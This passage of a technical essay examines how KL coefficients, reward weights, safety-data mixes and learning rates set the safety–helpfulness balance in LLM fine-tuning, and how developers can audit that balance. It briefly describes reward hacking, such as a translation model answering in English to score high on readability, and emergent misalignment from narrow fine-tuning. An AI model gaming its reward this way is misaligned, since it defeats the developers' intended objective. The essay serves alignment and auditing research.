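At each of these endpoints, moving slightly further from the reference would gain β points of reward per unit of KL, so the meaning of β depends on the units of the reward. If a developer doubles the reward's scale and leaves β at 1, the trained model gives unsafe answers 3.3% of the time instead of 8.4%. The result also depends on the reference model. If the reference is unsafe 60% of the time, training with β = 1 still leaves 36% of answers unsafe.

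### A fixed coefficient or a fixed distance

A developer can instead choose how far the model should move and let a controller set β. Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on weighted sums of a helpfulness and a harmlessness objective. They used a KL target of 0.1 for every run to compare methods and weights fairly. With a fixed β, one method could have scored higher only because it moved the model further from the reference.

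In the two-answer example, a target of 0.1 leaves 4.6% of answers unsafe whatever the reward's scale. The controller settles at a β of about 0.61 if the safe answer earns one extra point and 1.22 if it earns two, so the exchange rate now results from training instead of being chosen in advance.

A KL target can move the model further from the reference model than safety requires. If the reference model is already safe 98% of the time, perfect safety requires a KL of only 0.02. A controller with a target of 0.1 would keep lowering β, and the remaining KL would come from other changes that raise the reward, including those that exploit errors in the reward model. KL also counts every change in the output probabilities, so two models with the same KL from the reference model can differ in how much their refusals changed.

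In a simpler task, Takakura and colleagues used a fixed β of 10⁻⁴. One reward favored answers of 50 tokens and the other answers of 150, and each fell by the squared distance from its target divided by 256². An answer of 100 tokens therefore loses only about 0.04 points on each reward. If the reference model's lengths are spread evenly, the best policy for the equally weighted sum is a bell curve around 100 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 2 tokens at β = 10⁻⁴ and 57 tokens at β = 0.1. A coefficient of 0.1 would have left the length of answers only loosely constrained.

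### KL in the reward or in the loss

Developers can subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward or add it to the loss as a separate term. For a plain policy gradient, the two are equivalent on average, because

∇(E[r] − β KL) = E[(r − β log(π/π_ref)) ∇log π]

The right-hand side is the ordinary gradient for a reward that already includes the penalty.

Putting the penalty in the reward is no longer equivalent to putting it in the loss when GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation σ. If the penalty is in the reward, GRPO divides both the penalty and the original reward by σ, so the penalty keeps a relative weight of β within each group. If the penalty is in the loss, GRPO divides only the reward, so the penalty's relative weight is βσ. That is half of β in a group where σ is 0.5 and a twentieth of β where σ is 0.05. Doubling the reward's scale has no effect when the penalty is in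 the loss, because the division cancels the change.

The two placements differ most when all the answers in a group earn the same reward. If the penalty is in the reward, the answers then differ only in KL, and GRPO scales those differences up to full size whatever β is, as it did with the small brevity reward. If the penalty is in the loss, it still pulls with strength β. A developer who moves the penalty from one place to the other should therefore expect to retune β.

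Many GRPO programs estimate the KL for each sampled token as π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1 and differentiate this estimate directly. The estimate averages to KL(π ‖ π_ref), but its gradient averages to the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π). This gradient mainly discourages the model from dropping answers that the reference would give, and does less to stop it from adding answers that the reference would rarely give. The two divergences are almost equal when the model is close to the reference, so the difference matters mainly in runs where the model moves far from it.

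### A KL penalty against an easier solution

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as risky financial advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases this misalignment grew as the loss on the narrow data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, including cyclic ones and ones with restarts. None clearly improved behavior on other questions while fitting the financial data equally well. They also cite Soligo and colleagues' finding that models learn to give bad answers in general more easily than they learn to give them only on the narrow topic.

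*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) reports that a KL penalty suppresses emergent misalignment but also makes it much harder for a model to learn harmless tasks that differ from what it already does. Citing Soligo and colleagues, the paper adds that misalignment spreads again after very little training without the penalty.

A small example shows why no single coefficient is strong enough in general. Let a be a general change to the model and b a narrow one, and suppose that both help to fit the narrow data but a does so more efficiently. The penalty applies only to a:

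L = ½(a + 0.3b − 1)² + ½βa²

Without the penalty, gradient descent from zero ends at a = 0.92. With any positive β, the minimum is at a = 0, because b can fit the data alone. How close a run gets to that minimum depends on β and on the learning rate times the number of steps, ηT:

| β | a at ηT = 100 | a at ηT = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
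| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

With a coefficient one tenth as large, roughly ten times as much training is needed. The example also reproduces the drawbacks of the defense. At β = 1 and ηT = 10, the model's output is still 31% short of its target, which it would almost have reached without the penalty. If the developer removes the penalty at that point, training closes the gap mainly through the general change, raising a from 0.32 to 0.60.

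### The share of safety examples

In supervised fine-tuning, developers often set the balance between objectives by mixing safety examples into the data. Suppose 10% of the examples are refusals of 50 tokens and the rest are answers of 500 tokens. *LookAhead Tuning* (2025) writes the usual loss as a sum over the tokens of each answer, averaged over examples. This loss weights every token equally, and refusals supply only 5 of every 455 tokens, or 1.1%. The developer would have to multiply the refusals' loss by ten to give them a tenth of the total token weight.

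If the software instead averages over the tokens of each answer first, refusals have their full 10% share. Some programs average over the tokens in each small batch and then average the batches. The refusals' share is then 10% with one example per batch, 2.6% with two and 1.3% with eight. Developers often choose the batch size to fit the available memory, and in this example that choice changes the weight on refusals about eightfold.

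The token share is only a rough guide to influence. *LookAhead Tuning* cites evidence that fine-tuning mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer, and links larger changes there to a greater loss of safety. In the example, refusals make up 1.1% of all tokens but 10% of the tokens in the first five positions.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, show how little the nominal share can determine. They fine-tuned three chat models with LoRA on seven tasks, such as mathematics and translation, and added one safety example for every 100 task examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded, averaged over the tasks and three safety tests:

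| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, chosen at random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, chosen by DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, chosen at random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, longest answers | 53.7% | 57.3% | 83.1% |
| Aegis, chosen by DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made all three models less safe than using no safety data, while random examples from Aegis made them safer. Choosing the longest answers in Aegis increased the number of safety tokens but made the results much worse. Long answers in such datasets may be refusals less often, so length itself may not be the cause. The result still rules out token share as a measure of protection.

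DataRx selects refusals whose internal representations differ most from those of the model's answers to the same requests. Much of its advantage over random BeaverTails examples may come from using only refusals. Another method, which picked refusals evenly across categories of harm, lowered Llama's rate to 27.9%.

A cleaner test compared training on harmful requests that a model already refused with training on ones that it answered. The researchers paired both sets with the same one-sentence refusal, which kept wording and length constant. Training on the answered requests gave more protection in all three models. A plausible reason is that when a model already gives a refusal a probability close to one, another copy of that refusal produces almost no gradient, whatever its coefficient.

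Raising the share of safety data didn't reliably help either. When the researchers varied the data mix for school mathematics, more BeaverTails data made the models less safe. A little Aegis data helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised the success rate of harmful requests again. When safety improved, the models generally also refused more harmless requests.

### Weights on helpfulness and harmlessness

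In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen and Gemma models with five helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8, and put the remaining weight on harmlessness. Their method, RACO, computes a DPO loss for each objective and adds the weighted gradients. It then adds a correction that favors whichever objective would otherwise improve least, and limits each objective's contribution to the correction according to its weight.

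The same weights led to different behavior under different methods. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO's models were slightly less harmless and much more helpful than those from two competing methods. In another test, the researchers trained a Llama model to write summaries, with a weight of 0.8 on quality and 0.2 on conciseness. All the methods improved quality, but only RACO also improved conciseness. Whether an objective with a weight of 0.2 improves or worsens can therefore depend on the update rule.

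With unequal weights, the competing methods generally improved the favored objective at the other's expense, as expected. But the study compares the quality of whole Pareto fronts, which doesn't establish that equal increases in a weight produce equal changes in behavior. In the GDPO experiments on answer length, halving a weight barely changed the outcome, which is a reason not to assume that they do.

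A small worked example in the paper separates the weights from the update rule. Two objectives disagree completely about two prompts, and their weights are 0.05 and 0.95. CAGrad is the older method that RACO modifies. The last row follows from the loss formula:

| Update rule | L₁ | L₂ | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Plain weighted sum, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
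| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Exact minimum | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Chen and colleagues prove that, with exact gradients, RACO can only converge to points where the gradient of the weighted loss is zero. Because the losses in this example are convex, RACO would eventually reach the last row, and so would CAGrad, by the same argument. The differences after 100 steps reflect how far each method has progressed. RACO's better results on language models may also come partly from greater progress, or RACO may reach better minima. Chen and colleagues also retuned the strength of RACO's correction for each kind of model, from 0.4 for instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama to 0.8 for the base models.

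Normalizing the gradients changes what the weights do, even in a finished run. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) scales each objective's gradient to length one before weighting it. As in the earlier quadratic example, training with exact gradients and unequal weights then can't settle on a compromise, so the final model depends on when the developer stops training or how the learning rate falls. In the paper's tests on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, this rule usually gave better trade-offs than a weighted reward at helpfulness weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and slightly worse ones at 0.2 and 0.8.

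The effect of the weights also depends on how the developer plans to use the model. Takakura and colleagues consider answers on a scale from 0 to 1, with one reward that is highest at 0 and another that is highest at 1. With equal weights and no KL penalty, ordinary training produces a model that always answers 0.5, which earns 0.75 on both rewards. If each user will instead draw two answers and keep the one they prefer, the best model with the same weights spreads its answers evenly over the whole scale, and each type of user earns 0.83 on average.

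### Learning rate and the loss of safety

In a short run, a higher learning rate acts like a lower weight on earlier behavior, including refusals. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared learning rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ on their three models and seven tasks, without safety data. The higher rate substantially increased the loss of safety in all three models on most tasks. It also usually improved task accuracy, so a developer who tunes for accuracy alone will tend to choose the more damaging rate. Before fine-tuning, Mistral already complied with 65.5% of the harmful requests in one test, compared with 12.8% for Llama and 9.5% for Qwen, and it lost much of its remaining safety even at the lower rate.

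Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that such losses often come from poor optimization choices rather than an inherent trade-off. By choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps carefully, they reduced the share of unsafe responses, which started at 16%. The two findings are compatible. A badly tuned run can be worse than necessary on both safety and accuracy, so better settings can improve both. Once a run is on the Pareto front, any further gain in accuracy reduces safety. A developer can't tell which situation applies by comparing only two learning rates a factor of ten apart.

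Longer training doesn't always make a model less safe either. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models for five passes through the data. On tasks with checkable answers, harmful responses generally increased during the first two passes and then declined. By the end, the two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning, while the smallest model was less safe. It is therefore too simple to describe these runs with an implied weight on safety that falls steadily with training time.

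### Tuning coefficients against evaluations

Practitioners can reasonably reply that they try several coefficients and keep the model that does best on their evaluations, so nobody needs to read a coefficient of 0.05 as a statement of priorities. A KL coefficient of 10⁻⁴ is reasonable if it gives the intended behavior. If the evaluations cover what the developer cares about, the chosen model can reflect the right priorities even though its coefficients have no obvious meaning.

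The reply depends on evaluations, which can mislead. Vishnubhotla and colleagues note that developers typically choose fine-tuning settings by performance on the new task, which may be a poor guide to safety. Adding a safety test helps only if the test works on the fine-tuned model. After training on multiple-choice questions, some of their models answered harmful requests with a single letter, and an automated judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe. A developer who tuned against that judge would be treating a loss of ability as a loss of safety. The choice of benchmark and judge could also change whether fine-tuning appeared to make a model less safe.

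A developer who copies a recipe without repeating the search for its coefficients may get a different balance between objectives. A tuned coefficient compensates for the reward's scale, the optimizer, the starting model and which parts of that model training can change. A KL coefficient tuned for a penalty in the reward has a different effect when the penalty is in the loss. A safety mix that protects Llama may leave Mistral complying with a third of harmful requests, as the random Aegis examples did. Switching from full training to LoRA can change how much ability the model loses when trained on the same safety data.

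Copying coefficients from published recipes is often risky. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compare two widely cited methods for preserving safety during LoRA training, and find that their tests used different layers, ranks, learning rates, numbers of passes, harmful questions and judges. For another developer to reproduce the balance between objectives in reinforcement learning, a recipe would have to disclose not only the reward weights but also the rewards' units and normalization, the KL coefficient and where it is applied, and the optimizer settings.

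A developer can sometimes keep the priority out of training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, analyzes classifiers, such as a filter that decides whether to refuse a request. If missing a harmful request is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the filter should refuse whenever the probability of harm is at least 10%. In the ideal case, training with loss weights of 9 and 1 gives the same rule. Gans points out that regularization terms don't scale with these weights, so in practice the rule learned through weighted training depends on the model and the training setup.

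Suppose that 15% of the requests of some type are harmful, so the filter should refuse all requests of that type. The filter refuses when its score z is positive, and the original filter gives these requests a score of −2. If the loss includes a penalty of (λ/2)(z + 2)² for moving away from that score, the trained filter refuses them only when λ is below 0.125. Multiplying both weights by 10, to 90 and 10, expresses the same priority but raises this limit to 1.25.

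Gans recommends training the classifier without weights to estimate probabilities, then applying the 10% threshold, at least when priorities may change and its users can apply the threshold correctly. A developer who later decides that missed harm is only four times as bad can raise the threshold to 20% without retraining.

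## How to measure the trade-off a training run made

A run's coefficients rarely reveal how it balanced its objectives, so a developer who wants to know has to measure. Some methods need only logs or a checkpoint from an existing run, while others require new training:

| Method | What it needs | What it gives | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss ledger | Each objective's gradient and the parameter change at selected steps | The rise or fall in each loss at those steps | One or two gradient computations per objective at each logged step |
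| Reward shares | Every reward for every sampled answer | Each reward's share of the variance within a group | Almost none |
| Implied weights | A checkpoint and sample data for each objective | The weights for which this checkpoint could be a finished model | A few gradient computations |
| Paired runs | The training code and data | The slope of the trade-off under each optimizer or adapter | Often dozens of short runs |
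| Inferred reward | Answers from the model before and after training | A range of rewards that fit the change in behavior | Thousands of answers, plus a training run for a full test |

### Which losses each step lowers

A developer can keep a fixed batch of data for each objective, save the parameters before and after a step, and compute the first-order change in each loss as the dot product of its gradient and the change in the parameters. This calculation includes the effects of momentum, clipping and weight decay because it uses the step the optimizer actually took. Liu and colleagues' formula for Adam leaves out weight decay.

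*LCA* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2019) used this product to divide the change in a single loss among a network's parameters. In small image networks, only 50% to 58% of the parameters moved in a direction that lowered the loss at a typical step. An estimate based on a few sampled parameters can therefore easily get the sign of the total wrong. *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) applies the method to translation models.

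The first-order estimate can be very inaccurate because the gradient changes during the step. For networks trained with Adam, Lan and colleagues found that the estimate overstated the total fall in loss by 75% to 973%. They reduced the error to less than 0.1% by also computing gradients at the midpoint and end of each step. This made the method slow, since they computed every gradient on the whole training set.

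Averaging the gradients before and after the step is a correction that takes less computation. In the earlier quadratic example with equal weights, one step from θ = 0 to −0.4 lowers L₂ by 2.88. The starting gradient alone gives an estimated fall of 3.6, while the average gives exactly 2.88. If a developer logs every step, this average needs no extra computation, because the gradient after one step is also the gradient before the next.

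The ledger can also show which objective caused the movement. Adam's average m̂ is a weighted sum, so a developer can keep a separate average for each objective and split an AdamW step exactly:

Δθ = −ηP(w₁m̂₁ + w₂m̂₂) − ηλθ

Objective j then changes loss i by about −ηwⱼ gᵢ·Pm̂ⱼ, and weight decay changes it by −ηλ gᵢ·θ. This split doesn't show what would happen without one of the objectives, because removing it would also change P.

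In *Efficient Training of Multi-task Neural Solver for Combinatorial Optimization*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2023) built a similar table for twelve tasks, including route planning and packing, and used it to decide which task to train next. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) points out that Adam's divisors can reverse the sign of the total but not the sign of a single parameter's contribution. If a single parameter's contribution has an unexpected sign, the developer should look for momentum, decay or a logging error.

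Storing full gradients for a large model would take a lot of space. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents software that records gradients from an existing training loop without changes to its code. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum over tokens, in which each term is the outer product of two vectors, so the software can compute the inner product of two gradients from these vectors without building either matrix. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a 512-token text, the vectors take a quarter of the space of the full gradient.

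In speed tests, the software processed 512 texts with models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs, with each layer's gradient compressed by random projection. The largest reported training run recorded this way used a 7-billion-parameter model. Random projection mixes parameters together, so developers using Adam have to apply its division before projecting. Logging a random subset of the parameters avoids this problem.

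The ledger's main limitation is that later steps can undo or amplify a change, so it is better evidence about individual steps than about the finished model. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, estimated how removing one training example from one step would affect the final model, then checked the estimates by retraining. For GPT-2 trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, estimates from a formula that assumed plain gradient descent had a rank correlation of 0.48 with the true effects, while those from a formula for AdamW reached 0.84. But on Llama 3.2 1B, the AdamW formula's correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the learning rate rose from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 6 × 10⁻⁶.

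### Which reward drives the advantage

In reinforcement learning, a developer can see much of the balance before computing any gradient. If R is the weighted sum of the rewards rₖ, then reward k's share of the variance within a group is

shareₖ = wₖ Cov(rₖ, R) / Var(R)

The shares add up to 1, and a reward that conflicts with the total has a negative share. In Hu and colleagues' example with four answers, the large reward's share is 93.3%, slightly more than the 91.1% from its own variance, because the share also includes its covariances with the other two rewards.

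*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves a related formula for the correlation between each reward and GRPO's advantage. If two independent, equally weighted rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98, and their shares are 4% and 96%.

They also trained models to translate English into Japanese with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model earned 0.99 for readability by answering in English, which avoids difficult Japanese words. If the developers had logged the shares at the start of training, they could have seen that readability would dominate.

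Developers need to log the shares for each group, because a batch-wide figure can hide the problem. In the earlier example with a safety reward of 1 and a brevity reward of 0.05, brevity has a share of 0.2% in the group that differs in safety and 100% in the group that ties. These average 50%. If the developer sums the two groups' variances before dividing, brevity's share is only 0.5%.

The next step is to recompute every advantage with one reward removed. Without the brevity reward, the advantages in the tied group fall to zero, so brevity supplied that group's entire reward signal. The advantages in the other group barely change. The calculation must use the same pool of rewards as the training software.

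Wang did not log these shares but did test an early-warning rule based on how a reward's variance changes over time. The rule flagged all three collapses in a held-out set, 13 to 73 steps in advance, and gave at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

A reward can have a large share of the variance even when the model learns little from it. A random reward, for example, can supply most of the variance, yet its average effect on the gradient is zero. The shares also leave out anything the developer adds to the loss directly, such as a separate KL penalty.

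### Weights implied by a checkpoint

At the end of an ideal run, the weighted gradients cancel. An investigator who has a checkpoint but doesn't know the weights can therefore look for nonnegative weights that bring the sum of the gradients as close to zero as possible:

minimize ‖w₁g₁ + w₂g₂‖² with w₁ + w₂ = 1

The condition that the weights add up to 1 rules out the useless answer of setting both to zero. Suppose the gradients are g₁ = (2, −1) and g₂ = (−4, 2). Twice the first plus the second is exactly zero, so the implied weights are 2 to 1. For any two gradients, the solution is

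w₁ = (g₂ − g₁)·g₂ / ‖g₂ − g₁‖²

with w₁ set to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range. Here w₁ is 30/45, or two thirds.

*Trade-off preservation in inverse multi-objective convex optimization* (2017) traces this approach to Iyengar and Kang (2005). *Inverse multiobjective optimization* (Gebken and Peitz, 2019) uses the same condition to infer the objectives themselves from a set of good solutions. *Learning to drive via Apprenticeship Learning and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a version that infers reward weights from an expert driver's policy.

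The method can fail far from convergence. At θ = 0 in the quadratic example, the gradients are −1 and 9, so the implied weights are 9 to 1 even if the run used equal weights. With those implied weights, the gradients cancel exactly, leaving no remainder to reveal the error. A finished run with weights of 9 to 1 would produce this model, but the method does not recover the weights of the actual run. With many parameters, a large remainder often reveals that training has not converged.

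When all the gradients are near zero, noise dominates the estimate. If the gradients in the example are a thousand times smaller, an error of 0.01 in the first component of g₁ changes the implied weights from 2:1 to about 1:2.8. Noise also biases the estimate by lengthening both gradients. If it adds 100 to each squared length, the estimated ratio shrinks to about 1.1:1. Investigators can remove this bias by computing each gradient on two separate batches and taking products only between batches, but the estimate will still be imprecise.

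When a run uses adapters or freezes layers, the calculation must include gradients for the trained parameters only. Suppose the example has a third, frozen parameter, and the full gradients are (2, −1, 5) and (−4, 2, 3). Including the frozen parameter would make the implied weights nearly equal, when the correct ratio is 2 to 1. With LoRA, the investigator needs the gradients for the two thin matrices, and the result describes only the trade-offs that the adapter can make. The sum must also include the gradient of every other term in the objective, such as an L2 penalty.

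The method in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) does not require convergence. It finds the weights that make weighted sums of the objectives' gradients best match a series of observed steps. The formula assumes plain gradient steps, so an investigator would have to adapt it for Adam. In the earlier Adam example, the gradients were (3, −4) and (7, 5), and the first step moved both parameters equally. Fitting plain gradients to that step gives the first loss a weight of −0.05 and the second a weight of 0.16, although the run weighted the two losses equally.

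### Paired runs with one weight changed

A developer has to train again to learn what a different nominal weight would have done. In a paired comparison, two short runs share the starting model, random seed and data order but differ in one nominal weight. The slope of the trade-off is the difference between the runs in the second loss divided by their difference in the first. If both runs have converged, the slope should be near −w₁/w₂, where w₁ and w₂ are the nominal weights on the first and second losses.

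A small change in the weight gives a more accurate local slope. In the quadratic example with equal weights, the true slope is −1. Comparing that run with one at w₁ = 1.1 gives −1.05, and with one at w₁ = 2 gives −1.48. But noise can easily hide the effect of a small change.

Pairing reduces the noise. Suppose refusal rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and paired runs have a correlation of 0.8. The difference within a pair then has a standard deviation of 1.3 points, compared with 2.8 for unrelated runs. Five pairs give a standard error of about 0.6 points. The benefit may be smaller in reinforcement learning, because the runs diverge once they sample different answers.

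The slope can mislead unless the developer also reports the difference in each loss. If both losses improve, the original run was not on the Pareto front, so the slope does not measure a trade-off. If neither loss changes, the coefficient has little effect in that range, and the slope is a ratio of random fluctuations.

The developer can then repeat the comparison with another optimizer or adapter, tuning the learning rate separately for each. As with frozen layers, the developer should compare checkpoints at equal loss on the main task. Repeating this at several levels of task loss also shows whether one method is consistently better. Even a comparison of three weights and two optimizers, with five seeds for each combination, requires 30 runs.

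Several seeds are necessary because some training methods have more than one typical outcome. Wang also tried using a supervised loss instead of a reward to teach agents to predict their next observation. With the 8B model and the loss at full weight, two of three seeds collapsed and the third gave the study's best result with real predictions, so the average would not describe any of these runs.

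Short runs may end before Adam adjusts to a new weight or before a secondary reward takes over, so the slope can differ in the full run.

### Rewards inferred from behavior

An outsider who has access only to a model's answers can use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for rewards that could explain the model's behavior. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) developed a version for language models in *The Alignment Auditor* and tested it on Pythia, SmolLM and Llama models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. In the main tests, they used a toxicity classifier as the reward to train the models to avoid toxic text, so they could compare the inferred reward with the real one.

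Their audit compares answers to the same prompts from the model before and after training. It has three stages:

1. It fits a probability distribution over rewards, assuming that the trained model's answer usually earns more. Each candidate reward is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation of the text.
2. It adds data in five rounds to see whether the distribution narrows, and checks whether the reward becomes less certain on unusual inputs.
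3. It trains the original model on the average inferred reward and compares the result with training on the real reward.

The inferred rewards separated toxic from harmless text, and did so better with larger models. The two groups' average scores differed by 1.3 standard deviations for Llama 3.2 1B and 1.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. On a separate helpfulness dataset, the preferred answer received the higher reward about 73% of the time with both models. Training on the rewards from rounds two to five reduced toxicity about as much as training on the real reward. Training on the round-one reward made the model produce broken, repetitive text that avoided toxic words.

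The main difficulty is that many rewards can explain the same behavior. Suppose a trained model's answers are always both safer and shorter than before. A reward for safety, a reward for brevity and any mixture of the two then fit equally well. To tell them apart, an auditor needs prompts where the safer answer is longer. Some differences never show up in behavior at all. Doubling both the reward and the KL coefficient leads to the same finished model, so an auditor cannot work out the absolute size of either from the answers.

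Bou and colleagues treat the narrowing of the distribution as evidence that this ambiguity is shrinking, but more data generally narrows such a distribution even if the real reward is not a weighted sum of the chosen features. Their uncertainty measure also correlated at 0.989 with an input's distance from the training data, which is less impressive than it sounds because, for a linear reward, both quantities grow as the features move away from their averages. The third stage is a stronger test, but it shows only that the inferred reward works, and several different rewards might work.

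The study inferred a reward for one objective at a time and did not test whether the method can recover the balance between two. That balance would be easier to read from a reward with named features. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) uses eight, including helpfulness, harmlessness and length. Its reward scored an example answer higher than the model's answer 83% of the time for adult audiences and 91% for children. But when the reward was used to choose the best of 16 answers from a single model, its choice beat a random alternative only 58% of the time, not counting ties. Wiliński et al. suggest that the 16 answers were too similar. A reward can therefore describe how two models differ without being a good guide to the choices of either.

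### A worked audit

A constructed run with two parameters, x and y, is small enough to audit by hand. Suppose either parameter can improve helpfulness, but changing y does more damage to refusals:

H = ½(x + y − 1)² and R = ½(x² + 4y²)

The run starts with both parameters at zero, where the refusal loss R is zero. Its nominal weights are 1 for H and 0.25 for R. After three steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.2, it reaches x = 0.377 and y = 0.306, with H = 0.050 and R = 0.258.

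The ledger for the third step, using the average of the gradients before and after it, is:

| Source of the movement | Change in H | Change in R |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness gradient | −0.060 | +0.124 |
| Refusal gradient | +0.026 | −0.071 |
| Whole step | −0.034 | +0.053 |

The refusal term canceled 57% of the damage from the helpfulness gradient, but R still rose.

At the checkpoint, the gradients are (−0.318, −0.318) for H and (0.377, 1.224) for R. The implied weights are 3.0 to 1, compared with nominal weights of 4 to 1. The weighted gradients sum to a remainder that is 24% of their combined length, so the run has not converged. If the run continued to convergence, the method would recover 4 to 1 with no remainder.

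For the paired run, the auditor raises R's weight to 0.30 and repeats the three steps. H rises to 0.056 and R falls to 0.239, which gives a slope of −3.2. A small increase in helpfulness loss therefore comes with a decrease in refusal loss about 3.2 times as large.

Finally, the auditor freezes y and compares the runs at equal helpfulness:

| Helpfulness loss | R with both parameters trained | R with y frozen |
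|---|---|---|
| 0.050 | 0.258 | 0.233 |
| 0.020 | 0.273 | 0.320 |

Freezing y protects refusals early but makes them worse later, once the full run has shifted the work from y to x. The second row is a limit that the frozen run approaches but never reaches. An auditor who compared the runs at only one level of helpfulness could have recommended either method, depending on the level. For a real model, the audit should also include refusal tests, since a loss may not track how often the model refuses.

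To let an outsider repeat such an audit, a developer would have to keep at least:

- the starting model, the training code and the software versions;
- the formula, units, normalization and coefficient of every loss and reward, including any changes during the run;
- the list of trained parameters and, for an adapter, its rank, scaling and initial values;
- the optimizer settings, learning-rate schedule, clipping limit and numerical precision;
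- the random seeds and the exact batches in order, with every sampled answer and its separate rewards in reinforcement learning;
- the parameters and optimizer state before and after each audited step, with the data used to compute the gradients;
- the test prompts, sampling settings and judge, with results from every run, including failed ones.

Even with this record, a repeated run may not match exactly, because GPUs can round the same calculation differently. Deng and colleagues found that these differences were small compared with the other errors in their estimates. Storage is a bigger obstacle. For a model with 8 billion trainable parameters, the weights and Adam's two averages take about 96 gigabytes per saved state at 32-bit precision. A developer could save a few full states and log only the ledger and the rewards at other steps. An outsider without access to the weights can still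 recompute the reward shares from the logged rewards and coefficients.
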